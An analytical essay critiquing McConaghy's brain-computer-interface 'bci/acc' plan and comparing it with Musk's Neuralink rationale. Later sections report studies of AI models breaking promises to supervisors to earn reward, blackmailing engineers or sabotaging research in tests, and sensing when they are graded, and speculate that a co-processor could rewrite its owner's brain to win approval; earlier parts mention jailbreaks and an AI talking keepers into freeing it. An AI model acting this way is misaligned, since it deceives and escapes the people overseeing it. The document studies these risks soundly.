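# Criticisms of Trent McConaghy's arguments on merging with AI and on AI DAOs

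## McConaghy's case for brain-computer interfaces, and how it compares with Musk's

Trent McConaghy is an AI engineer and the founder of Ocean Protocol, a project that combines AI, data and blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many independent computers keep in sync. He argues that humans should speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces so that they can keep pace with future machines far more intelligent than people. In a related argument, which he has made since 2016, he says that AI combined with blockchain organisations could own wealth and escape human control. Little published criticism names him. The podcaster Jim Rutt challenged him at greatest length, in a 2024 interview. Most other relevant objections come from people writing about Elon Musk, merging with machines in general or autonomous software agents.

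McConaghy began in chip design. He recalled in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222* that his first company had AI invent analog circuits on its own, but engineers found so many of the results unusable that the company brought human designers back into the process. He then moved to blockchains. In his Foresight Institute profile, *Trent McConaghy*, he mentions early NFTs (blockchain certificates of ownership) and says his current focus is Ocean Predictoor, a service that publishes AI predictions over a decentralised network. He therefore has an interest in the decentralised future he predicts, because his products serve it, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong.

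A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. It is invasive if a surgeon implants it and non-invasive if the user wears it. Today's uses are mostly medical. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), published by MIT, describes systems that restore communication to people who cannot speak and control of their surroundings to people who cannot move. Merging goes much further, joining a human brain to computing hardware so closely that the two act as one mind. Vance reports in *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley already call the moment when this happens "the Merge". McConaghy wants to merge in order to compete with artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans at all or nearly all tasks. He calls his proposal bci/acc, after "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a movement of technology optimists who want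 to build faster.

### The premises of bci/acc

McConaghy put the case to Rutt in February 2024 and has repeated it in several slide decks. It comes to six premises:

1. ASI is near, perhaps three to ten years away.
2. It may not respect human interests.
3. Slowing AI down, caging it, unplugging it and aligning it after the fact all fail.
4. Only a mind on comparable hardware can compete with it.
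5. What holds back a joined brain and computer is low bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between them, in bits per second.
6. Market demand and fear of AI will drive people to adopt the technology.

On The Jim Rutt Show, McConaghy gave a window for ASI that, counted from the interview, runs from early 2027 to early 2034. He based it on his reading, the people he talks to and the surge in demand for chips. Rutt suspected that ASI was more than ten years away. If ASI arrives early in McConaghy's window, millions of people will not have brain interfaces in time, and he conceded that humans are losing the race. If it arrives late, his plan has more time to work but is somewhat less urgent.

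McConaghy argues that humans are a thousand times smarter than ants and give no thought to what ants want, and that ASI would relate to humans in the same way. He does not predict that ASI will be hostile. The chance that it respects human rights might be 10 per cent or 90 per cent, and his argument requires only a real chance that it won't.

The weight of the argument then falls on the failure of everything else. McConaghy, in *bci/acc*, a deck of 85 slides, goes through the alternatives at great speed, and he filled in some of the reasoning for Rutt:

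- Slowing AI down works only if every party complies, and the race between the United States and China gives each side too much to lose.
- Letting go, on the view that AI is the next step in evolution, gives up the role in the future that people want for themselves.
- Speeding up so that everybody has powerful AI might let many systems check one another, but it does not stop AI from overtaking people.
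- Unplugging fails because a superintelligence would already have spread itself across decentralised networks that, like Bitcoin, nobody can switch off.
- A more secure cage still has human keepers, and an intelligent prisoner can talk a gullible keeper into opening it.
- Asking a human-level AI to solve the problem gets no argument at all, only a clown emoji.
- Wrapping safeguards around a finished model leads to endless jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model to ignore its restrictions.

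The remaining alternative is to try to align an AI while growing it, even if it will end up a thousand times smarter than its makers. McConaghy's slide proposes to "start with 1x", that is, with a system no more capable than a person. bci/acc is largely this idea applied inside the user's head.

McConaghy gives reasons to think each alternative remedy is insufficient alone, but he doesn't show that they would be useless together or that a brain-computer interface would do better. He argues that a slowdown in AI development would not last and would not solve the underlying problem. But he also thinks humans are behind AI, and he told Rutt that he hoped teamwork between humans and machines would buy time, so a partial slowdown, even for a year, would help his plan. Similarly, jailbreaks show that present safeguards can be bypassed, but not that nobody can build better ones.

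McConaghy's case for giving people hardware comparable to AI's starts from the growth in computing power. He measures that power in persons, with one person equal to 20 petaflops (20 thousand trillion calculations a second), his figure for a human brain. By 2024 he could point to systems with a hundred persons' worth or more. Rutt objected that brains still have a large advantage in parallel work, because some 100 trillion synapses can all be active within the same second. McConaghy replied that graphics chips also work in parallel and that demand for them was exploding. He argued that whatever touches silicon improves exponentially, so brains must touch silicon, either through uploading or through interfaces. Uploading, which means copying a mind onto a computer, remains an unsolved scientific problem, and both men thought it too far off to matter here. Interfaces, in McConaghy's view, have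 become mainly a matter of engineering. His argument about silicon overlooks the possibility that chips may well double in power every two years without the electrodes that connect them to living tissue doing the same.

Bandwidth matters to McConaghy's plan for two reasons, and the first is that it limits how much computing power a person can use. People think faster than they can talk, so a person who could reach a silicon co-processor (the computing hardware that the BCI connects to the brain) only at the speed of language would waste most of it. McConaghy's *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a co-processor with at least a hundred times the brain's storage and computing power, all "held back" by the link. Another of his decks, *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies*, gives the figure as a million times, with a thousandfold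 gain in bandwidth. He doesn't derive either figure, and they are best read as illustrations.

The brain-computer link is also meant to keep the AI under control. AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. McConaghy imagines the same process running inside one person in real time, with the brain correcting its co-processor directly. The co-processor has to start weak, because a powerful one on a low-bandwidth connection would feel like a separate being and might drift away from its owner's goals. Its power can grow as bandwidth increases. This is the "start with 1x" answer again, and without enough bandwidth the scheme would lose both its capability and its safety.

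### Two routes to adoption, and the end state

McConaghy wants brain-computer interfaces to have at least millions of users and preferably billions, which means solving the problems of engineering, regulatory approval and public acceptance. On The Jim Rutt Show, he described two orders in which to solve them.

Neuralink takes the implants-first route, which is to build a high-bandwidth device, get it approved as a medical treatment, and leave acceptance by healthy people until later. The masses-first route starts with a wearable consumer product: scalp electrodes (EEG), near-infrared sensors that detect blood flow close to the skull, or eye-tracking glasses. Regulators require much less of these products. McConaghy's candidate applications include sending text messages by thinking, querying a chatbot silently, searching a recording of one's own life, and conversing in pictures, where each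 person steers an image generator and sends the other the result. Users would then want more performance, until only implants or optogenetics (genetically altering neurons to respond to light) could provide it.

Rutt was not persuaded by the first step. He had bought Google's smart glasses, found no use for them and given them away, and he doubted that anybody would wear a bulky device to send slow messages when a phone was within reach. He reckoned that a new product must be about five times better than the old one. McConaghy agreed but could not name an application that would meet that standard; he hoped that dozens of companies would try and a few would succeed. That hope is reasonable for an entrepreneur, but it is a rather weak premise for an argument about human survival, because a market that takes fifteen years to find its product would be too late.

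McConaghy also relies on fear of AI to drive adoption. In his slides, he predicts that Western governments will permit implants for healthy people because of AI risk, or else that "hungry smaller nations" will do so first. He complains that regulators spend 95 per cent of their attention on the safety of a device for one narrow ailment and 5 per cent on the risk to everybody. This prediction is hard to reconcile with his view that the same governments will be unable to act on the same fear to slow AI down. The two views may be consistent, since permitting something is easier than coordinating a halt with a rival. But approval would only make implants available, and adoption would still depend on healthy people wanting brain surgery.

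The final stage goes beyond an interface and replaces the biological brain. The co-processor starts with perhaps a tenth of the brain's power, then matches it, and over a lifetime reaches a thousand times as much. By then, McConaghy supposes, most of the person's thinking happens on silicon. At 90, with the body failing, the person disconnects the biological brain as one would clip a fingernail and, on his account, remains the same "you". The solarpunk slides put such minds on a blockchain to keep them independent, alongside minds that began as AI. McConaghy sees a benefit larger than survival, since minds without bodies could travel at the speed of light and, as he likes to say, reshape the cosmos.

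### Musk's rationale for Neuralink

A similar fear led Musk to a similar proposal. In 2014, according to Contrary Research, he warned that AI could be "more dangerous than nukes", and he took the idea of a high-bandwidth interface from the "neural lace" in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. That August he posted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads the main system, after which it is no longer needed. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and its first human patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024.

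In a 2023 post, Musk said he aimed to raise bandwidth a thousandfold or more. He explained why in August 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Neuralink's long-term aim, he said, is a closer symbiosis between humans and AI, and the obstacle is slow communication. Even a benign AI that communicates at terabits per second would get bored with people who manage a few bits per second, because it would be "like talking to a tree". He thought the implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years. He also suggested that such an AI might want a purpose from humans. He compared this to the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, which is much smarter than the limbic system, the seat of basic drives, but spends its effort trying to keep the limbic system happy. In his view, phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and AI might join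 it.

Musk was still making the bandwidth argument in September 2026. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) reports that he told Chinese state television that human output peaks at about 100 bits per second, and that anything that raises it will improve alignment between people and machines. He also conceded, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), that present devices fall far short of the interface he has in mind. By his own numbers, a thousandfold gain would raise human output to 100,000 bits per second, and a machine working at a terabit per second would still be ten million times faster. If the problem is that humans seem like trees to machines, that gain would not solve it.

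Then, in October 2026, Musk changed the meaning of his old warning. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he said humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still voiced concern about AI safety. Two weeks later, he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that he doubted people could keep final control over machines vastly smarter than themselves, in an interview published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). Asked for the most important principle of alignment, he chose truth-seeking and curiosity, built into the AI itself, and did not mention brain interfaces.

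### Where the two cases part

McConaghy and Musk mostly agree on the threat. Both expect very capable AI soon, and both think nobody can stop the race. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports Musk's July 2026 forecast that such AI may come by about 2031, which is within McConaghy's window. But Musk offers a reason for Neuralink that holds even if AI turns out friendly, whereas McConaghy's case depends on a serious chance that it does not. Musk is also pursuing other approaches. He runs an AI company, xAI, and hopes to influence the technology from within, while for McConaghy, in the words of his Foresight profile, "bci/acc is the path".

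Musk and McConaghy also want bandwidth for different things. Musk talks about the connection between people and an external AI. McConaghy means the connection between a brain and its own co-processor, which he wants to have much higher bandwidth than the co-processor's link to the outside world. His version is easier to achieve in that nobody has to communicate with a rival ASI at a terabit per second, but it requires the enhanced human to be able to compete with that ASI.

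Musk would roll the technology out to patients first. He told Fridman that augmentation of healthy people could follow once thousands had used the implant for years at minimal risk, although he would happily give patients better than normal abilities in the meantime. Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025) describes Neuralink's plan to grow to thousands of implants and eventually millions. This gradual rollout is medically sensible but hard to reconcile with his forecast for AI. McConaghy's wearables are meant to avoid that delay by building demand before the surgery is ready.

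McConaghy and Musk may disagree most sharply over data. Musk's statements about symbiosis don't specify who would control the data an implant reads, and his approach depends on one company's hardware. McConaghy calls privacy of thought almost certainly the biggest obstacle to mass adoption. Adapting a Bitcoin slogan to "not your keys, not your thoughts," he proposes that users hold the cryptographic keys to their own neural data, on infrastructure that no firm or government owns. He admitted to Rutt that nobody has a full solution yet.

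In 2024, Musk wanted humans to ultimately remain the source of will, with their brains intact and AI serving them. By October 2026, his view was close to the one McConaghy calls "letting go" and rejects. McConaghy insists that humans keep participating, but his way of ensuring this requires them to stop being biological.

### Which objections to Musk also reach McConaghy

One objection to claims like Musk's is that human thought runs at only about 10 bits per second, so a faster connection between brain and computer would have little to transmit. If it is right, Musk has one less reason to build implants, though they would still have medical value. The objection is more serious for McConaghy because he relies on the faster connection to let the brain govern its co-processor.

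快科技 reports scientists' warnings about the long-term safety of implants, along with fears for mental privacy and a wider gap between social classes. The surgical concerns apply later to McConaghy's plan than to Musk's because McConaghy would start with headsets, which avoid surgery and might be cheap enough to spread widely. But he accepts that high bandwidth will eventually require something invasive, which raises the same questions about safety and price. The complaint that one billionaire's company would sit between people and their thoughts does not apply to McConaghy's design, though it is unclear whether that design can be built.

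Critics can also charge Musk with building the technology he warns about. A version of this charge applies to McConaghy too. He runs no frontier AI laboratory, but he promotes decentralised networks for training and running AI, and he says such networks are the reason nobody will be able to unplug it.

Objections to Musk's picture of a bored AI do not apply to McConaghy, who never relies on it. Doubts about personal identity apply to McConaghy's case but not to Musk's. A Neuralink patient who moves a cursor by thought is plainly still the same person, and would still be there if the implant failed. McConaghy asks people to switch off the brain they were born with, assuming that whoever remains on the chip is them.

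## Whether bandwidth is the limit, and whether the technology can arrive in time

McConaghy bases his case for a faster link between brain and computer on introspection. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that he thinks faster than he speaks, and most people would probably say the same of themselves. But if thinking is no faster than talking, a faster link would transmit no more information, and low bandwidth isn't what limits the combined system.

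### How fast people think

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate how much information people handle per second when they act, perceive or memorise. They count the different things a person could have done in a given time and convert that number to bits, where each extra bit doubles the possibilities. They ignore variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An expert typist produces ten characters a second, each carrying only about one bit because English is so predictable, which gives 10 bits per second. Someone narrating a presentation at a comfortable pace conveys 13 bits per second.

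Muscles may limit how fast people type and speak, so Zheng and Meister looked at contests that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A world-record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards took in about 18 bits per second, and the record holder for memorising binary digits took in about 5. The senses gather at least a billion bits per second.

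Zheng and Meister can't fully explain the gap, but they attribute much of it to people following only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. The mind feels richer than this because a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and all of them seem present at once. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead of Neuralink's electrodes.

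They were criticising Musk, but the arithmetic applies equally to McConaghy, whose slides promise at least a hundredfold gain in bandwidth. If deliberate thought runs at 10 bits per second, it will use 1 per cent of the capacity of a link that can carry 1,000 bits per second.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the exact figure contested, and gives about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. Part of the difference probably comes from how much each estimate allows for the predictability of language. The exact figure hardly matters here, because a person who thinks at 50 bits per second still has no use for a link that carries thousands.

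A more serious weakness is that all these measurements depend on behaviour, so they would not detect a fast stream of thought that people never reported. Zheng and Meister accept that nobody can directly test whether a brain takes in information faster than it can be read out. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats the size of any faster inner stream as an open empirical question. McConaghy could still be right, and an implant that let a healthy person convey ideas several times faster than speech would be strong evidence for his view. At present his only evidence is the feeling that he thinks faster than he talks, which Zheng and Meister's account would also lead us to expect.

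The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the objection more bluntly in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*. He argues that controlling a computer with your mind is the same as controlling it with your hands, since people take in and put out information at about talking speed whatever the medium. He concludes that telepathy with machines would be a rather useless product. Hoel was also writing about Musk, and he relies on the same figure of 10 bits per second, so his post adds no independent evidence. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, had already reached a similar view in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), where the bottleneck seemed to him to be the speed of human thinking more than the bandwidth of communication.

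### What a faster link could still do

Matt Angle replied to Zheng and Meister in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. His company, Paradromics, makes brain implants, so it has an interest in the answer. He separates the information a person conveys from the recording rate, which is the amount of raw neural data a device has to capture to find that information. A speed camera needs a high-resolution image to read a number plate, even though the plate has only a few characters. Similarly, a device may have to record a great deal of brain activity to recover 10 bits per second of intention. Jiang agrees, because the relevant signals are noisy and spread widely across the brain.

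This is a good argument for building implants with many electrodes, but it doesn't support McConaghy's premise. It explains why a BCI needs a high recording rate to match speech, but gives no reason to expect a BCI to be a hundred times faster than speech. It also counts against starting with wearables. Angle warns that slow human decisions don't make a cheap EEG headband good enough, just as a short number plate doesn't make an eight-pixel camera good enough.

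Angle also replies that the figure leaves out most of experience. He imagines a carnival game in which a player sees a picture of a cat or a dog and throws a basketball into the left or right hoop. The decision carries one bit, but the player also watches the screen, aims, and feels the ball leave the hand. A paralysed player could tell a robot "left" and score just as well, but would miss the rest of the experience. For patients this is a strong reason to want rich connections. McConaghy could use it to argue that healthy people would enjoy such a device too, but a more vivid experience doesn't help anybody compete with a superintelligence. Angle sells the hardware, so it carries some weight when he concedes that the slowness of thought seems to upend the idea that BCIs will let people transcend their bodies. He suggests that if any part of a person needs replacing, it may be the thinking.

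McConaghy had already offered an answer in February 2024, six months before Zheng and Meister's paper appeared, arguing that people needn't be confined to words. Speech is a one-dimensional stream, whereas a mental image is two-dimensional, and he hopes that people who exchange images or even raw brain signals will gradually develop new languages. As evidence that brains adapt, he points to telegraph operators who learned Morse code so well that they heard it as speech.

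Pictures probably suit some content much better than words, such as a face or the layout of a house. But the size of an image file is a poor guide to how much the sender has conveyed. Suppose an image generator offers a thousand candidate pictures and the user picks one every second. The user conveys about 10 bits per second, because 2^10 is roughly a thousand, and the generator supplies the remaining detail. The friend who receives the picture faces the same limit in taking it in. New languages may not escape this limit either. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* notes that fast-spoken languages pack fewer bits into each syllable, so all languages convey information at a similar rate, which suggests that the limit lies in the people rather than the language. The telegraph operators show that a brain can learn a strange code until it works about as well as speech, but not that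 it can go faster than speech.

A better reply for McConaghy is that Zheng and Meister's limit applies to what the whole person does, while the two halves of a brain communicate without sentences. A co-processor that joined in before thought narrows to a single stream might raise the limit itself. Jiang lists signals that such a device could pick up, including errors, emotions and words a person considers but never says. Saturnin Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (2026), which comes close to McConaghy's position, proposes using brain signals to train AI, so that it learns human values and intentions directly instead of inferring them from what people write and make. That use doesn't require anyone to think or talk faster. But Pugnet also relies on the weaker argument when he complains of a "bandwidth problem" and blames keyboards and screens for people's trouble in steering AI.

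This version of the plan needs a very different machine. To exchange signals with the brain as its own regions do, a device would probably need hundreds of millions of two-way connections, and it would have to carry away the heat they produce. Nobody yet knows how to make neurons and chips share a thought, rather than have the chip decode one. McConaghy's view that interfaces are now mainly an engineering problem is true of devices that decode intended speech, but an interface that could get around the 10-bit limit is still a scientific problem.

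### What implants do today

Human trials so far have aimed at restoring lost abilities. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that on 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a trial named LINK. It is the first pivotal trial of an implanted BCI in the United States, meaning a late-stage study that a company uses to apply for approval. People with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, may be eligible. Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants, and its device remains experimental. Grill (2026), in a roadmap for the *Journal of Neural Engineering*, counts only "tens of individuals" across the field with implants that record single neurons, up from none twenty years earlier.

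Electrode counts have grown slowly by the standards of computing. The NeuroPort array, first implanted in a patient in 2004, has 96 electrodes, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand, and Precision Neuroscience's array, which lies on the surface of the brain, has about four thousand. That is a doubling every four to six years, which is arguably exponential growth, but at less than half the pace McConaghy quotes for chips.

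Zheng and Meister report that one well-known implant decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, which is about 5 bits per second by their method. Angle says current implants are about as fast as average typing and texting. This helps people who cannot speak a great deal, and better implants could help them further before any limit on the speed of thought matters. A healthy person who already talks at 160 words a minute would not communicate any faster with current implants.

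Writing to the brain is much less advanced than reading from it. The neural engineer Takashi Kozai describes the state of the art in *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (2026). When researchers stimulate the part of the brain that handles touch, one electrode may produce a buzzing in a finger and the next a tapping, and they find out which only by asking the person. Stimulating the visual area produces scattered spots of light that don't form a picture. Getting a single electrode to produce one such sensation takes months. Kozai argues that a convincing artificial world would take millions of electrodes, which wouldn't fit in the skull without damaging or removing much of the brain. McConaghy can avoid this problem at first by showing the computer's replies on glasses, but the user then takes them in only at ordinary reading speed.

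The safety record is reasonably good for patients with few other options. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* reports that participants in BrainGate, a long-running research programme, had about 0.49 serious adverse events per 1,000 days, or one every five and a half years per person. The figures cover more than 12,000 days of use. Researchers saw no device-related brain infections, permanent disabilities or deaths, and the most common problems were skin reactions. Newer devices that sit entirely under the skin may do better. But McConaghy wants at least millions of users, and at BrainGate's rate a million people would have nearly 180,000 serious events a year.

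Even that rate is uncertain for long-term use. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, find that studies are small, some overlap, and long-term monitoring is incomplete. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* explains that scar tissue can also weaken an implant's signal over time. This matters a great deal to a plan in which the link must work for most of a lifetime.

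A regulator can accept such risks for a person who is losing the ability to speak, but it is much harder to accept them for a healthy person who wants an advantage. Success in treating patients also provides little evidence about the benefits for healthy people. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) treats invasive enhancement as a separate subject that raises further questions about autonomy, inequality and the nature of the self.

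### Whether wearables can fill the gap

Rutt doubted that McConaghy's wearables would find a killer application, and he also doubted that their eye-tracking or near-infrared sensors could ever carry enough information to deal with a superintelligence. McConaghy said that near-infrared light can detect images in the visual cortex, at the back of the head. Rutt suspected that it reached only the first stage of visual processing and that a fast language of images would need deep implants. McConaghy replied that implants might not be necessary for this.

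McConaghy's own experience supports Rutt. In the 1990s he tried a finger sensor that was supposed to let players steer a skier in a video game by thinking, and he hit about 70 per cent of the poles. The result impressed him, and he kept buying new devices for years, but he told Rutt that the signal was never good enough to build a company on.

McConaghy was also wrong to say that Stephen Hawking typed all his books by EEG, which would have shown that the technology has worked for decades. Hawking chose letters and words with a hand-held switch and, when his hand became too weak, with an infrared sensor on his glasses that detected movements of his cheek. His case shows how much a person can do with a very slow link, but both devices relied on muscle movement rather than EEG.

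Non-invasive devices have produced remarkable results in laboratories. Jiang cites a 2023 experiment in which Jerry Tang and colleagues reconstructed the gist of stories that people heard or imagined, but they used an MRI scanner, which fills a room. The researcher Damien Coyle thinks five to ten years is a plausible horizon for consumer headsets, according to Atlantico's *Connexion cerveau-machine* (2026). That would make them common between 2031 and 2036, about when McConaghy's plan needs users to be moving on to implants.

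### The two timetables

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Task length isn't the same as intelligence, and the trend may not last, but it fits McConaghy's window for ASI, 2027 to 2034, better than it fits Rutt's later guess.

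If McConaghy is right about how fast AI is advancing, his own plan looks less likely to work in time. Neuralink took almost three years to go from its first human implant to permission for a pivotal trial. According to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), an automated news summary, researchers will follow LINK's participants for 24 months. Even if surgeons operated on all of them early in 2027, the full results would not arrive until 2029. By then, if METR's trend continued, the length of tasks AI can handle would have grown a hundredfold. Approval would cover a group of severely ill patients. To go from about 30 users to a million by early 2034, Neuralink would have to double its users roughly every six months for seven years, and most of them would be healthy people, for whom no regulator has approved an implant.

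Others who want to enhance humans have reached similarly discouraging estimates. In *We have to Upgrade* (2023), the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argued, much as McConaghy does, that people will lose control of AI unless they become superintelligent themselves. He guessed that people had about six years of control left and that upgrading would take about 15, which puts the loss of control around 2029 and the upgrade around 2038. He acknowledged that humanity would not upgrade in time on its current course. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thought even 15 years hopelessly optimistic, because nobody has a prototype that makes healthy people much more intelligent, and testing one would probably take that long alone.

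McConaghy's best hope is that AI will speed up the work. McCaleb listed this among the ways to shorten the wait, and it is quite plausible for decoding software and electrode design. AI cannot so easily shorten a two-year follow-up, because researchers still have to wait to see what happens to the patient. AI powerful enough to remove such obstacles might also be the system that people wanted the implants to protect them from. Shulman added that, on current prospects, enhanced humans would keep up with advanced AI for no more than a few weeks or months, so most of the benefit would have to come from better decisions early on.

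Pugnet is more hopeful. He thinks that controlling AI from outside can work for the next few years, and that people should use this time to settle the terms on which they merge with it. On this view, the success of bci/acc depends on the ordinary safety measures that McConaghy dismisses. Another commenter on McCaleb's post had studied neuroscience to enhance human intelligence, but left the field when AI advanced faster than he expected. He estimated that the work would require delaying AI by about 20 years, and concluded that working to delay AI would achieve more than working to speed up enhancement.

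## Whether a merged human keeps human values and keeps pace

McConaghy's plan would fail if the enhanced person stopped wanting what people want or could not compete with AIs that are not merged with a person, even if the interface arrived in time and carried as much information as he hopes.

### How the brain would control its co-processor

As a safeguard, McConaghy would start the co-processor weak, have the brain correct it constantly, and add power only as bandwidth grows. He hopes this shared history will keep it part of the person even when it has a thousand times the brain's computing power. On The Jim Rutt Show, he expected the method to work until the silicon was as powerful as the brain, or perhaps five times as powerful, but he was less sure beyond that. A new intelligence might emerge on the silicon, and its owner might experience it as themselves or as something like a child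 that they can guide but that makes its own decisions. The difference matters because a child a thousand times smarter than its parent would effectively be an independent ASI.

McConaghy is hopeful because people easily come to treat tools as part of themselves. He argues in his slides that a bicycle becomes part of its rider and a keyboard part of its typist, and that a brain-computer interface (BCI) will become part of its user because "we are all natural-born cyborgs". He credited the phrase to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, but it comes from the philosopher Andy Clark, whose *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) describes how readily people make tools part of their thinking.

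Clark's point applies well to tools like a bicycle, which has no goals and never works out what its rider would like to hear. A co-processor that reasons is more like a horse. A good rider and a horse can feel like one body, but the horse can stop obeying the rider when something frightens it.

The feeling of ownership is also easy to produce. In the rubber-hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported in 1998, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and a person's hidden hand in time with each other, and many people soon feel that the rubber hand is theirs. So an owner's sense that the co-processor is "me" would be weak evidence that it shares their aims. The co-processor's own claim to be the owner would be even weaker evidence, since McConaghy himself told Rutt that the silicon side will insist it is you whether or not it is.

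### What feedback teaches

That leaves the brain's corrections to keep the merged human's values human. But a system corrected by feedback can earn approval either by sharing its judge's aims or by learning what the judge rewards, and its behaviour looks the same in both cases while the judge is watching.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell these apart in AI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. The documents taught one copy that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other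 copy learned the reverse. In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a version from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. With more training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

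Højmark and colleagues' result undermines the idea that a shared history keeps a growing system loyal. A co-processor could behave well at every stage from a tenth of the brain's power upwards while tracking its owner's approval rather than the owner's interests. However, the researchers were not writing about brain interfaces, and a model without safety training provides little evidence of how often a co-processor would go wrong.

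They also warn that, in the extreme case, a system that seeks reward may try to take over the process that gives the reward. A chatbot can flatter the people who rate it, but a co-processor that writes to the brain can alter the brain directly. If the co-processor is rewarded whenever the brain approves, changing the brain may be the easiest way to win approval. A faster link would make this easier, even as it gives the brain more control over the co-processor.

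McConaghy could reply that a brain would have access to its co-processor's internal activity, whereas a grader mostly sees outputs. This has some support. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that a monitor of one model's internal activity detected awareness of grading in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Some of this awareness never appeared in the model's written reasoning. But engineers built that monitor to detect such awareness, and nobody knows whether a brain would learn to spot a similar pattern in its own co-processor.

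The more encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). An older Claude model took a harmful option, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research, in 22 per cent of test runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In the most efficient training material, the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of one) worked about as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit.

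This shows that training can instil values that carry over to quite different situations, as McConaghy's argument requires. But the method that worked best is very different from his. From constant correction, a system learns which actions its judge accepts, much as it did from the first set of examples, which helped only a little. Carefully written explanation helped most. The rate of harmful behaviour was 19 per cent without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

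Explanation doesn't require a fast link either. Three million tokens is roughly 2.25 million words, which a person could dictate at 160 words a minute in about 230 hours. Few people could dictate moral advice of that quality, but more bandwidth wouldn't help them do so. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat for reward if its training encourages this, and that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved.

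The owner's corrections may also matter less than what the co-processor learned before the owner got it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A useful co-processor would almost certainly come with a great deal of prior training. Two people with the same character who gave the same corrections might then end up with different second minds because they bought from different manufacturers.

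### How much a brain could check

Zheng and Meister estimate that people think at about 10 bits per second, which suggests roughly how much a brain could supervise. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so the owner could give about ten a second. If the co-processor made 10,000 decisions a second (a number chosen only for illustration), the owner could judge about 0.1 per cent of them.

Verdicts that are easy to predict carry less than one bit. If only one decision in a hundred deserved a "no", each verdict would carry about 0.08 bits, and an owner working at 10 bits per second could in theory judge about 124 decisions a second, or 1.2 per cent of them. But the owner also has to understand each decision before judging it, so even ten a second is a generous estimate.

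Managers and auditors also check samples, and sampling can work well against repeated errors. If the owner inspects a random 0.1 per cent of decisions and the co-processor goes wrong in a thousand of them, the owner has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the errors (1 − 0.999^1000). If it goes badly wrong just once, the chance is 0.1 per cent, and one ASI-level mistake might be enough to do serious harm.

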